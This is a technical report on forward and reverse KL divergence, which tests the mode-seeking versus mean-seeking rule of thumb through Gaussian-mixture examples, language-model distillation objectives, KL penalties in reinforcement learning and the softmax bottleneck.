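# Forward and Reverse KL Divergence: Mode-Seeking, Mean-Seeking and Language-Model Token Distributions

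## The two directions of KL divergence and how language models use them

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. In machine learning, it is often used as a training objective, where training adjusts a model's distribution q until the divergence between q and a target distribution p is small. The measure is not symmetric, so there are two possible objectives. Forward KL, or KL(p||q), averages over outcomes drawn from the target, while reverse KL, or KL(q||p), averages over outcomes drawn from the model.

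According to a common rule of thumb, minimising reverse KL makes the model concentrate on one high-probability region of the target and neglect the others (mode-seeking). Minimising forward KL supposedly makes it spread over the whole target, including the improbable regions between its peaks (mean-seeking, or mass-covering). The usual illustration fits a single bell curve to a target with several peaks. People who train language models have adopted this rule. For example, *MiniLLM* (2023), a method for compressing language models, uses it to justify reverse KL, on the grounds that a small model should get the large model's main modes right and ignore the minor ones.

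Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, dispute the rule that forward KL is mean-seeking and reverse KL is mode-seeking. They argue that it assumes a single-peaked q and continuous distributions, that language models have neither, and that both directions reach the same solution after enough training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, likewise find that the intuition "does not necessarily transfer well" to reinforcement learning. However, *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two objectives train very differently when the vocabulary is huge and the small model is much weaker than the large one. Wu and colleagues also expect a difference in training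 runs of ordinary length, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

### Next-token distributions

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt plus the tokens so far make up the prefix. For each prefix the model computes a score z(j), the logit, for every token j in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

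q(j | prefix) = exp(z(j)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

With a vocabulary of three tokens, softmax turns logits of 2.08, 0 and 0 into probabilities of about 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, because exp(2.08) is about 8. If the logits can take any finite value, softmax can produce any set of positive probabilities that sums to one, but it cannot produce an exact zero.

The model draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process with the longer prefix. A language model therefore defines one distribution for each possible prefix, and a single set of parameters has to produce all of them.

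Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is. It is the average negative log probability, H(q) = −Σ q(j) log q(j), with natural logarithms here and throughout. It is zero when one token has all the probability and greatest when all tokens are equally likely. The entropy of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) is 0.64, and the maximum for three tokens is log 3, about 1.10.

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the distributions of another, the teacher, which is usually larger. In one experiment, Wu and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 into one with 120 million parameters. In the formulas, p stands for the teacher, or the target generally, and q for the student, or whichever model is being trained.

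### Both formulas on three tokens

For distributions over a vocabulary the two directions are

forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ p(j) log [p(j) / q(j)]

reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ q(j) log [q(j) / p(j)]

Both divergences are zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens the probabilities (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the student gives them (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The third token contributes nothing to either sum because both models give it the same probability. Forward KL is then 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = −0.235 + 0.555 = 0.320. Reverse KL is 0.8 log(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.376 − 0.139 = 0.237. The positive term in forward KL comes from the second token, to which the student gives less probability than the teacher does, while the positive term in reverse KL comes from the first, to which it gives more.

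The table starts from this pair and then pushes one probability towards zero, first in the student and then in the teacher.

| Teacher | Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.320 | 0.237 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.899, 0.001, 0.1) | 2.103 | 0.521 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.9, 0, 0.1) | infinite | 0.529 |
| (0.5, 0.499, 0.001) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.563 | 0.676 |
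| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.570 | infinite |

### What each direction penalises

Forward KL weights each token's log-ratio, log(p/q), by the teacher's probability p. If the teacher gives a token substantial probability, forward KL grows to infinity as the student's probability q approaches zero. *An Introduction to Variational Inference* (Ganguly and Earp, 2021) explains that q must therefore stay above zero wherever p is above zero to keep forward KL finite. This property is called zero-avoiding.

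Reverse KL weights the log-ratio by the student's probability q, so a token that the student never produces adds nothing to the sum. If q is above zero, the sum goes to infinity as the teacher's probability p goes to zero. The divergence is therefore finite only if q is zero wherever p is zero, a property called zero-forcing. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) describes reverse KL as avoiding "false positives", outcomes that the model produces but the target rules out, and forward KL as avoiding "false negatives".

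Reverse KL can rise when a model drops a token, even though the dropped token itself contributes zero. The token's probability has to go to the others, where it raises q/p. In the table, dropping the second token altogether raises reverse KL from 0.237 to 0.529. *TMPO* (2026), a method for training diffusion models, includes the argument that a policy can collapse to a single mode under reverse KL without penalty because outcomes with zero probability contribute zero, but this leaves out normalisation.

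If the student gives zero probability to a set of tokens that hold a share m of the teacher's probability, the lowest reverse KL it can reach is −log(1 − m), which it gets by keeping the teacher's proportions on the remaining tokens. This minimum is 0.01 when the student drops 1% of the teacher's probability, 0.51 when it drops 40% and 2.30 when it drops 90%. Conversely, if the student puts a share m of its own probability on tokens to which the teacher gives zero probability, forward KL is at least −log(1 − m) and reverse KL is infinite. Each direction therefore has an unlimited penalty for one kind of error and a finite, often quite small, penalty for the other. The student can avoid both errors if q can match p exactly, which depends on the approximating family, the set of distributions the model can represent.

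Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, so when both models use it, neither KL divergence becomes infinite, and the penalties grow slowly as a probability approaches zero. In the example, each tenfold cut in the student's probability for the second token adds roughly 0.92 to forward KL, and each tenfold cut in the teacher's probability for the third adds roughly 0.23 to reverse KL. For language models, the "forcing" and "avoiding" effects are therefore finite, and other terms in the sum can outweigh them.

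A small KL divergence in either direction also limits how much the student can miss. By Pinsker's inequality, if the divergence is δ, no outcome's probability can differ between the two distributions by more than √(δ/2). For example, a reverse KL of 0.02 means that no token's probability is off by more than 0.1. The inequality holds for both directions because the size of the difference doesn't depend on which distribution comes first, although *TMPO* presents it as a diversity guarantee for forward KL that reward maximisation with reverse KL lacks.

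### Where each direction occurs

Which direction a method uses often comes down to which distribution one can sample from and which probabilities one can compute.

Forward KL equals the cross-entropy, −Σ p(j) log q(j), minus the teacher's entropy, H(p). Training the student does not change H(p), so minimising forward KL is the same as minimising cross-entropy, or maximising the average log-probability that the student gives to samples from p. This is maximum-likelihood training, and it requires only samples from p. That suits pretraining, where there is plenty of text but no way to look up the probability of a sentence under "the distribution of internet text". Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation*, therefore treat both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (further training on example responses) as forward-KL distillation from an implicit teacher.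 They note that reverse KL cannot be used in these cases because it would require the teacher's probabilities.

Ordinary distillation keeps the forward direction but replaces the single observed token with the teacher's probabilities for the entire vocabulary, and sums the divergence over the positions in a text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) recommends forward KL after comparing the two directions with a teacher of 1.82 billion parameters and a student of 546 million. The student's cross-entropy on the data was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. However, cross-entropy on data is itself a forward-KL measure, so this result was expected and is weak evidence about the quality of the text the student writes.

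Reverse KL splits up in the same way, with the roles exchanged: it is −Σ q(j) log p(j) minus the student's entropy H(q). Here the entropy changes during training, so it has to stay in the objective. ICLR Blogposts' *On LLM Knowledge Distillation* gives a formula in which minimising reverse KL means maximising the teacher's log-probability of the student's output plus the student's entropy. The entropy term works against collapse onto a single token. In the three-token example, a student that put all its probability on the first token would lower the cross-entropy from 0.876 to 0.693, but its entropy would fall from 0.639 to zero, so reverse KL would rise from 0.237 to 0.693.

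Reverse KL was standard in variational inference long before it was used to distil language models. Variational inference approximates a posterior, the distribution of hidden variables given observed data, with a simpler distribution q. Bayes' theorem gives the posterior up to a normalising constant that is usually impractical to compute. Forward KL requires averages under the posterior, which are usually impractical to compute as well. Reverse KL requires averages under q, which is chosen to be simple, and the unknown constant only adds a fixed amount to the objective. Ganguly and Earp give this as the reason for using reverse KL. The direction was therefore chosen for convenience, and its tendency to settle on one mode was a side effect.

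On-policy distillation has the same structure. It trains the student on text sampled from the student itself, whereas off-policy training uses text from another source, such as the teacher. The student generates a response, the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token, and the difference log q − log p at a sampled token is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL at that position. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* uses the negative of this difference as the reward for each token. The company lists mode-seeking among the advantages, saying that the student learns one specific behaviour instead of spreading probability over several worse ones. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes token-by-token reverse KL as the method's default objective. But Zucchet and Linderman point out that one can also sample text from the student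 and compare the two models with forward KL at each prefix, provided that the teacher's full distribution is available.

The other large use of reverse KL is in reinforcement learning of language models. Training maximizes the expected reward of the model's responses minus a penalty β KL(q||p), where p is a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage, and β sets the penalty's strength. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, say the penalty is meant to keep the model from drifting too far, for instance to preserve the diversity of its samples. Reverse KL is the easier direction to estimate because the responses again come from q. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the whole objective, including the reward, as a reverse KL and contrasts it with the forward KL of supervised fine-tuning.

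### Names and letters

In this report, forward KL always means the average under the target p, and reverse KL the average under the trained model q. Names and notation vary in the literature. Minka calls the forward direction inclusive and the reverse direction exclusive. Ganguly and Earp also give the names moment projection (forward) and information projection (reverse). *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses "teacher-to-student" for forward KL and "student-to-teacher" for reverse KL. *TMPO* swaps the letters, using q for the target and p for the policy.

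Reinforcement learning papers differ in which direction they call forward and which they call reverse. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) follows the more common usage, in which KL(reference||policy) is forward and KL(policy||reference) is reverse. Tang and Munos start from KL(policy||reference), so they call KL(reference||policy) reverse. They show that a popular implementation of the KL penalty, which differentiates a sampled estimate of KL(policy||reference), follows the gradient of KL(reference||policy) instead. A reader used to the common naming would take their statement that the code "incidentally minimizes reverse-KL divergence" to mean that the code is correct.

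Even when a paper labels its KL formula correctly, its experiments may use the other direction. Zucchet and Linderman mention an example from self-distillation, in which a model with extra information acts as its own teacher. A 2026 paper on this method reports using reverse KL, but its code uses forward KL.

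## Fitting one Gaussian to several peaks: the classical result

The standard illustration of the rule has a target with two separate peaks and a model that can have only one. Suppose the target is a mixture of two Gaussians (bell curves):

p = 0.6 N(0, 1) + 0.4 N(10, 1)

Here N(μ, σ²) is the Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². A sample from p comes from the bell curve around 0 with probability 0.6 and from the one around 10 with probability 0.4. The approximation q must be a single Gaussian, so training can change only its mean and standard deviation. Because the outcomes are continuous, the KL formulas use densities instead of probabilities and integrals instead of sums.

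### Forward KL matches the mean and variance

Only the cross-entropy part of forward KL depends on q. For a Gaussian q with mean μ and variance σ², the cross-entropy equals

½ log(2πσ²) + [v + (m − μ)²] / (2σ²)

where m and v are the mean and variance of the target. Whatever σ is, the expression is smallest at μ = m. Setting the derivative with respect to σ² to zero then gives σ² = v. The best Gaussian therefore has the same mean and variance as the target, a result that statisticians call moment matching.

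In the example, the mean is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The variance is 1 within each peak plus 0.6 × 0.4 × 10² = 24 between the peaks, or 25 in total, so the standard deviation is 5. The remaining divergence is log 5 minus the entropy of the weights (0.6, 0.4), which is 1.609 − 0.673, or about 0.94.

Only the target's mean and variance affect the fit. If the target were a single broad Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 5, forward KL would give the same q. Minka states the general result for exponential families, whose members have the form exp(Σ νⱼgⱼ(x)) for some fixed features gⱼ. Minimising forward KL over such a family gives each feature the same average under q as under the target. For Gaussians the features are x and x², which is why q matches only the mean and variance.

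The fitted curve is highest at x = 4, where the target's density is 0.00008, compared with 0.24 at the first peak. About 42% of the fit's mass lies more than three of the peaks' own standard deviations from both peaks, where the target has 0.27% of its mass.

This happens because forward KL averages over samples from p, and almost none of those samples fall in the valley. Putting mass there increases the divergence only by leaving less for the peaks. Missing a peak increases it much more. A Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has a log-density of about −51 at x = 10, and 40% of the target's samples lie around that point. A Gaussian also has only one peak, so if q's density is reasonably high at both 0 and 10, it must be at least as high as the lower of those two values everywhere in between. A family with two-peaked members could cover both peaks and leave the valley empty.

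### Reverse KL has an optimum at each peak

For reverse KL the average is over q, and the logarithm of a sum of two Gaussians has no simple average, so there is no equally neat formula. But if q stays close to the first peak, the second contributes practically nothing to p there, and

KL(q||p) ≈ −log 0.6 + ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The bracket is zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1 and positive everywhere else. The first peak is therefore a local minimum, with a divergence of −log 0.6 = 0.51. The same argument around x = 10 gives a local minimum with a higher divergence, −log 0.4 = 0.92. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) finds such local minima numerically in the same kind of one-dimensional example, once the peaks are far enough apart relative to their width.

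| Gaussian q | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| mean 4, standard deviation 5 | 0.94 | 3.71 |
| mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 19.3 | 0.51 |
| mean 10, standard deviation 1 | 29.3 | 0.92 |

The wide Gaussian has a high reverse KL because its samples often land where p is tiny. At x = 5 the target's density is about 0.0000015, so each sample there contributes a term greater than 10 to the average. The wide fit's higher entropy lowers reverse KL, but only by log 5 ≈ 1.61 when the standard deviation is 5 instead of 1.

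Reverse KL can have a local minimum besides the fits at the two peaks. If the weights are equal, a Gaussian with mean 5 and a standard deviation of about 4.2 is one, with a reverse KL of about 3.3. Narrowing it raises the reverse KL by moving mass into the valley, and widening it does so by moving mass beyond the peaks. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the surface is almost flat around mean 4 and standard deviation 4.1, so gradient descent that starts from the forward-KL fit can stall there before reaching a peak. Minimising reverse KL by gradient descent therefore does not guarantee a narrow fit, even in the textbook example.

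### The exact result for peaks that do not overlap

The value −log 0.6 is an approximation for Gaussians, whose tails always overlap a little, but it is exact when the components share no outcomes at all. Let the target be P = Σ πᵢPᵢ, with weights πᵢ and components Pᵢ that occupy separate regions. Inside the region of Pᵢ, the density of P is just πᵢ times the density of Pᵢ, so the ratio of Pᵢ to P is 1/πᵢ at every point. Averaging its logarithm gives

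KL(Pᵢ||P) = −log πᵢ

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove this in *CoDMD*, a paper on distilling video generators, and conclude that a student that can copy only one component does best by copying the heaviest. Their more general form is KL(Q||P) = KL(Q||Pᵢ) − log πᵢ when Q lies entirely within the region of component i. The best choice therefore depends on how well Q fits the component as well as on the component's weight, and may not be the heaviest. Suppose the 0.6 component in the example were two distant peaks of 0.3 each. A single Gaussian could cover only one of them, giving a KL divergence of 1.20, so the best choice would be the 0.4 peak, at 0.92.

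Lu, Stuart and Weber (2016), in *Gaussian Approximations for Probability Measures on R^d*, prove a corresponding theorem for smooth targets in any number of dimensions. As the peaks narrow, the Gaussian with the lowest reverse KL converges to a single peak and takes on its local shape, and the divergence converges to −log of that peak's weight. A peak's weight is its probability mass, which depends on width as well as height, so the best Gaussian can fit a low, broad peak rather than a tall, narrow one.

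Reverse KL does penalize missing modes, although Zhang and colleagues go on to say that it "never penalizes the absence of other modes". In their own formula, −log πᵢ is the penalty for leaving out everything except component i. The student incurs this penalty because no distribution in its family has a lower reverse KL. If Q may divide its mass among the components in shares aᵢ, and copies each one perfectly, its reverse KL is Σ aᵢ log(aᵢ/πᵢ). This is 0.51 with all the mass on the first peak, 0.33 with just 5% moved to the second, and zero at shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Lu and colleagues likewise show that if the target has n peaks and the family allows mixtures of n Gaussians, the lowest reverse KL goes to zero as the peaks narrow.

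### When the peaks overlap

If the components overlap, P is at least πᵢPᵢ everywhere and larger in places, so KL(Pᵢ||P) is less than −log πᵢ. A fit that covers several components also no longer has to put mass where P is nearly zero. Moving the second peak of the example from 10 to 2 lowers the reverse KL of the first component from 0.51 to 0.24. The moment-matched Gaussian, which now has mean 0.8 and standard deviation 1.4, has a reverse KL of about 0.01. Reverse KL therefore also favours a fit over both peaks, and the choice of direction hardly matters.

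Reverse KL favours a narrow fit to several peaks because the density between them is low, so it does not favour one when the peaks merge into a plateau. Minka writes that if a target consists of 100 identical Gaussians in a row that form a plateau, the optimal q is only as wide as one of them. Minka uses this example to illustrate zero-forcing, a property ascribed there to a group of divergences that includes reverse KL, but the claim does not hold for reverse KL. If the Gaussians have standard deviation 1 and stand one unit apart, a q as narrow as one of them has a reverse KL of about 3.2, while a q with standard deviation 20 has about 0.7.

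In more than one dimension, the arrangement of the peaks matters too. In *Mode Collapse of Mean-Field Variational Inference*, Sheng, Wu and González-Sanz (2025) study reverse-KL fits in which q must treat the coordinates as independent, as in the common mean-field method. For well-separated components, they bound the mass that the best fit gives to each and find that collapse depends crucially on the components' relative position. In two dimensions, for example, a q with independent coordinates can exactly match two round peaks that differ only in horizontal position, by having two humps horizontally and one vertically. If the peaks lie on a diagonal, two humps in each coordinate would produce four peaks, two of them where the target has almost no mass. Sheng and colleagues therefore add a rotation to the family, which improved coverage in their experiments.

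### Where the picture comes from

*Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* (2026) credits the mode-seeking description of reverse KL to a 1999 paper by Jordan and colleagues and to Minka's 2005 report. Minka was comparing algorithms for approximate inference in Bayesian networks, and fitted one Gaussian to a mixture of a tall, narrow Gaussian and a short, wide one. He varied a parameter α that defines a family of divergences, with reverse KL at α = 0 and forward KL at α = 1. The best fit represents only the peak with the most mass when α is a large negative number, and covers the entire target when α is a large positive number. The fit changes smoothly in between, and fastest around α = 0.5. Minka attributes mode-seeking to zero-forcing, which applies when α ≤ 0 and strengthens as α decreases, so reverse KL is its mildest case.

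Minka's setting also removes the usual requirement that q sum to one. Leaving a region out of q then adds exactly that region's mass to the divergence, because the rest of q does not have to grow to compensate. In the example above, the fit would be the first peak at its true height, 0.6 N(0, 1), with a divergence of 0.4 instead of 0.51.

The same report also gives a discrete example. Two binary variables, x and y, are always equal. Both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent. Forward KL reproduces each variable's own probabilities correctly, but as a result it gives the two impossible combinations, (0, 1) and (1, 0), a total probability of 3/8. Reverse KL puts all the probability on (1, 1), and has a second, worse local optimum at (0, 0). As in the Gaussian case, the effect arises because the approximating family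 is too restricted to contain the target. It does not require continuous distributions, although Wu and colleagues list continuity among the rule's assumptions. Minka concluded that no divergence is inherently superior and that the choice depends on which properties of p one wants to preserve.

Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* made the picture standard teaching material. It shows a two-peaked target in two dimensions, the broad Gaussian that minimizes forward KL, and two alternative narrow fits, each a local minimum of reverse KL. Later textbooks repeat the picture. Fitting by forward KL is called moment projection because the fitted Gaussian matches the target's moments.

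By the late 2010s, researchers were also using the picture to explain the quality of generated samples. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) cites Goodfellow (2016) for the suggestion that forward KL's "mean matching" might explain why some image generators produced poor images. On this view, reverse KL is more useful if good samples matter more than covering the whole dataset. A dropped peak, which in variational inference was an unwanted side effect of a convenient objective, could therefore be acceptable in an image generator.

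### How it entered language-model distillation

Two distillation papers applied the argument to language models in 2023 and drew different conclusions from it. *MiniLLM* fits a single Gaussian to a mixture in both directions and uses the result as a model of distillation, with whole responses as the outcomes. It argues that forward KL works well in text classification because there are only a few classes. In open-ended writing, the teacher's distribution can have many more modes than a small student can express. A student trained with forward KL then gives too much probability to the teacher's "void regions", responses that the teacher would almost never generate, and produces them when it generates text by itself. Reverse KL would let the student concentrate on responses that it can produce and to which the teacher gives high probability.

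The argument is weakest where it extends the toy example to the student. A single Gaussian can have only one peak, but a small language model's next-token distribution can have several, which is the basis of Wu and colleagues' objection. The small model is limited because it must use the same parameters for every prefix, and the toy example has no equivalent constraint.

*MiniLLM* does offer one observation in support. Forward and reverse KL scored about the same on prompts whose reference answers had at most five tokens, and the advantage of reverse KL appeared on longer answers. *MiniLLM* explains that there are few possible short answers, so the student can cover most of the teacher's modes. However, all the methods scored poorly on the short answers, probably because the training data consisted mostly of long ones, so the similar scores are weak support for this explanation.

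Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *f-Divergence Minimization for Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, start from the same picture but regard both outcomes as failures. They argue that forward KL, being zero-avoiding, makes the student spread its probability widely over the vocabulary, and that a student with limited capacity may then fail to capture any of the teacher's modes. With reverse KL, the student may learn only one or a few of them. Their method, f-DISTILL, therefore includes two symmetric measures: Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares teacher and student with their average, and total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Forward KL came out slightly ahead on one measure of translation quality, an exception in their results. They suggest that this is because a sentence has few correct translations, so the teacher in effect has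 a single mode and forward KL has no separate modes to average over.

Wen and colleagues make a sign error in part of their argument that reverse KL does not spread the student out. They write that the student's entropy term penalises a widely spread student, but that term rewards spread. The teacher's low log-probability for outcomes between or outside its modes is what keeps the student narrow.

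### Three claims inside one rule

The rule combines three claims, about penalties, the best fit and training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* moves through them in one sentence, saying that reverse KL penalises the model only where it places mass, which "tends to encourage mode seeking", so the model can concentrate on one mode and ignore others. Each step needs its own justification.

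The claim about penalties follows from the formulas and holds for any two distributions, whether Gaussian or softmax. But the penalties alone do not determine where the minimum is.

How much the forward and reverse KL optima differ depends on the approximating family. They are very different when a single Gaussian is fitted to distant peaks. If the family contains the target, both directions have their minimum at q = p, even though they penalize other choices of q differently. A family that nearly contains the target falls between these cases. By Pinsker's inequality, a small minimum in either direction rules out large errors at that optimum, so the two optima can differ greatly only if the family fits the target badly in at least one direction.

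Even when both directions have the same optimum, training may not reach it. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* lists sufficient student capacity and exact optimisation as conditions for the two directions to be equivalent. In *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024) show how reverse-KL training can fail even when the family contains the target. Their target was a mixture of two Gaussians with weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and one of their models was a normalizing flow, a neural network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one. The flow covered both peaks when they were 5 standard deviations apart, but at 6.2 it started to form two clusters and ended with one.

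They then fitted a mixture of two Gaussians, which can match the target exactly, and the fit failed in two ways. In some runs, one component moved to a peak and the other's weight shrank to zero. When they fixed the weights at their correct values, both means could move to the same peak. They also analysed the fixed-weight case with the means' distance from the origin fixed at its correct value, and found that a stable collapsed state exists only above a critical separation. The starting positions of the two means then determine whether training ends in that state. The divergence is convex as a function of the distribution q, but not as a function of the means, which gradient descent adjusts.

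Forward-KL training does not have quite the same problem, because its samples come from the target and so include every peak in proportion to its weight. Reverse-KL training uses samples from q, which may never reach a peak that q has missed. A change in the training schedule can also help reverse KL. *Annealing in variational inference mitigates mode collapse* studies a two-peaked Gaussian target with an approximating family that contains it. Training starts at a high temperature, which flattens the target and makes the valley between the peaks shallower. With a suitable cooling schedule, training finds both peaks even where it would otherwise always collapse. Annealing leaves the divergence, the family and the final target unchanged, so the collapse in those cases comes from the path of training.

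## What a mode and a mean are when the outcomes are tokens

In the Gaussian example, the forward-KL fit puts much of its mass between the two peaks. A vocabulary has no region between tokens, because their order is arbitrary. Renumbering the tokens in both models leaves the KL divergence unchanged, since each term in the sum depends only on the two models' probabilities for one token.

*WASD* (Na, Shin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the question of what one sits on in the living room and the candidate answers "sofa", "couch" and "apple". Suppose the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A student that moves 0.1 of probability from "sofa" to "couch" has a forward KL of 0.038 and a reverse KL of 0.045. A student that moves the same amount to "apple" has the same divergences, although "apple" is a much worse answer.

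The number of peaks in a token distribution also depends on how the tokens are numbered. A bar chart of next-token probabilities may show several peaks, but sorting the tokens from most to least probable always leaves just one. Wu and colleagues object that a student's distribution need not be single-peaked. Their objection is useful because softmax with free logits can produce any distribution that gives every token a positive probability, and this remains true however the tokens are numbered.

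### Why the real line is different

KL divergence between densities on the real line does not depend on the order of points or the distance between them either. For the target with peaks at 0 and 10, the forward-KL fit is the Gaussian with mean 4 and standard deviation 5. If we swap the stretch from 3 to 7 with the stretch from 103 to 107 in both distributions, about 30% of the fit's mass moves from the valley to a place far from both peaks, and the divergence is still 0.94. But the rearranged fit is no longer a Gaussian. Order matters in the classical example only because the approximating family consists of Gaussians.

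For a single token distribution with free logits, "mean-seeking" has no literal meaning, because no token is the average of "sofa" and "apple" or lies between them. The student can still give too much probability to tokens that the teacher considers unlikely, but those tokens can be anywhere in the vocabulary. "Mode-seeking" makes more sense, since a student can concentrate on some of the teacher's likely tokens and neglect others.

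### Adding distances between tokens

Some distillation methods add a measure of distance between tokens. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is found by turning one into the other, multiplying each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, and taking the smallest possible total. If "sofa" is at distance 0.2 from "couch" and 0.9 from "apple", moving 0.1 of probability from "sofa" to "couch" adds 0.02 to the total, while moving it to "apple" adds 0.09.

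Na and colleagues compute the distances from the teacher's token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Calculating the exact transport cost is too slow for a large vocabulary, so they add an entropy term that makes it faster. This term moves the minimum away from the teacher's distribution, so they subtract half the cost of transporting each distribution to itself, which puts the minimum back at q = p.

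To test whether the distances matter, they distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 into a 0.1-billion-parameter one using three sets of distances between tokens. The average score for overlap with reference answers was 23.94 with the real distances, 23.47 when they randomly reassigned the distances among tokens, and 22.08 when all distances were equal. About three quarters of the gain over equal distances remained even when the distances were attached to the wrong tokens. The remaining half a point suggests that using the tokens' meaning helps a little, but the scores come from only three training runs per setting.

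When the loss uses distances between token embeddings, a student can be mean-seeking in the literal sense. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, their embeddings are at right angles, and a third token that the teacher never produces has an embedding halfway between them. The cosine distance, one of the measures that Na and colleagues use, is then 1 between the two likely tokens and 0.29 from each to the third. If the student had to put all its probability on one token, the transport cost would be 0.5 for either likely token and 0.29 for the middle one. Reverse KL would be 0.69 for either likely token and infinite for the middle one, while forward KL would be infinite for all three.

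### How output embeddings bring back "between"

Language models also have a weak geometry of their own, even when the training objective is KL divergence. The logit of token j is a dot product of two vectors:

z(j) = h · w(j)

The hidden state h depends on the prefix, while the output embedding w(j) is the same for every prefix. Both have D entries, and D is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) considers the matrix of true next-token log-probabilities, with one row per prefix. It shows that if D is less than this matrix's rank minus one, the model must get the distribution wrong for at least one prefix, whatever its parameters. This limit is called the softmax bottleneck.

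Apart from a constant shared by all tokens, log q(j) is linear in w(j). A token whose embedding is halfway between those of two other tokens therefore cannot be less probable than both of them, just as a Gaussian cannot have a dip between two points. If the embeddings are fixed and h is free, the softmax distributions form an exponential family with the embedding's entries as features. By the moment-matching result that Minka states, the best fit under forward KL then has the same average embedding as the target.

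Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, study what happens when four embeddings form a parallelogram. Their example is a sentence about a jester who must bow to either the woman or the king, where the next word should be one of those two. In many models, "woman" plus "king" is roughly equal to "queen" plus "man". Write a and d for "woman" and "king", which are at opposite corners, and b and c for "queen" and "man". If w(a) + w(d) = w(b) + w(c) exactly, the logits have the same relation, and so

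q(a) q(d) = q(b) q(c)

Suppose the target gives "woman" and "king" 0.45 each and the other two words 0.05 each. The product for "woman" and "king" is 0.2025, and the product for the other two words is 0.0025. Because these products aren't equal, no hidden state can produce this distribution.

The condition is the same as requiring two binary variables to be independent, as in Minka's discrete example, so one can work out the best fits exactly. If these four words are the whole vocabulary, they are:

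| | woman | king | queen | man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Best forward-KL fit | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best reverse-KL fit | 0.5625 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |

Reverse KL has a second, equally good fit with the probabilities of "woman" and "king" exchanged. The classical contrast between mode-seeking and mean-seeking reappears in a milder form, since the reverse-KL fit also gives "queen" and "man" almost four times their target probability. The strength of the contrast depends on the target. If the target puts 0.49 on each of the two likely words and 0.01 on each of the others, the best reverse-KL fit puts about 0.95 on a single word. If those probabilities are 0.4 and 0.1 instead, forward and reverse KL both give the uniform fit.

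Real embeddings form parallelograms only approximately. If one corner is off by a vector of length ε, the logarithm of the ratio between the two products can be as large as ε times the length of h. In Chang and McCallum's example, ε is below 0.01 and h is no longer than 20, so the log-ratio is at most 0.2. The target above requires a log-ratio of log 81, or about 4.4, so with the same limit on h, ε would have to be at least 0.22.

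### What the parallelogram does to GPT-2

To measure the effect, Chang and McCallum wrote sentences in which the last word could be either of two words from such a parallelogram. They fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on these sentences with its output embeddings frozen, and tested it on word pairs that were not in the fine-tuning data. They compared the ordinary softmax with a mixture of three softmaxes, which averages three distributions from different hidden vectors and so does not have to satisfy the product rule.

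When the two words were at opposite corners, perplexity on the validation set was 2.30 with the ordinary softmax and 1.75 with the mixture. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the correct word, so lower is better. For words at neighbouring corners, the perplexities were 2.11 and 1.87. The gap was larger for opposite corners, as expected from the geometry, but it varied a lot by type of word. On the test set, for words at opposite corners, the mixture lowered perplexity from 3.30 to 2.18 for common capitals and their countries, but only from 2.95 to 2.82 for family words.

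One of their sentences says that the speaker has been to Paris and Germany and loves one of them more. The ordinary softmax gave "Paris" 0.893, "France" 0.045 and "Germany" 0.033, while their version with several softmaxes gave "Paris" 0.544 and "Germany" 0.389. The parallelogram cannot fully explain the ordinary softmax's result. Its other two corners are "France" and "Berlin", and "Berlin" can have at most the remaining 0.029, so the product for "Paris" and "Germany" is more than 20 times the product for "France" and "Berlin". The model's embeddings therefore allow some departure from the equal products that an exact parallelogram would require. Cross-entropy training minimises forward KL, but this lopsided result also differs from the even spread that an exact forward-KL fit would have.

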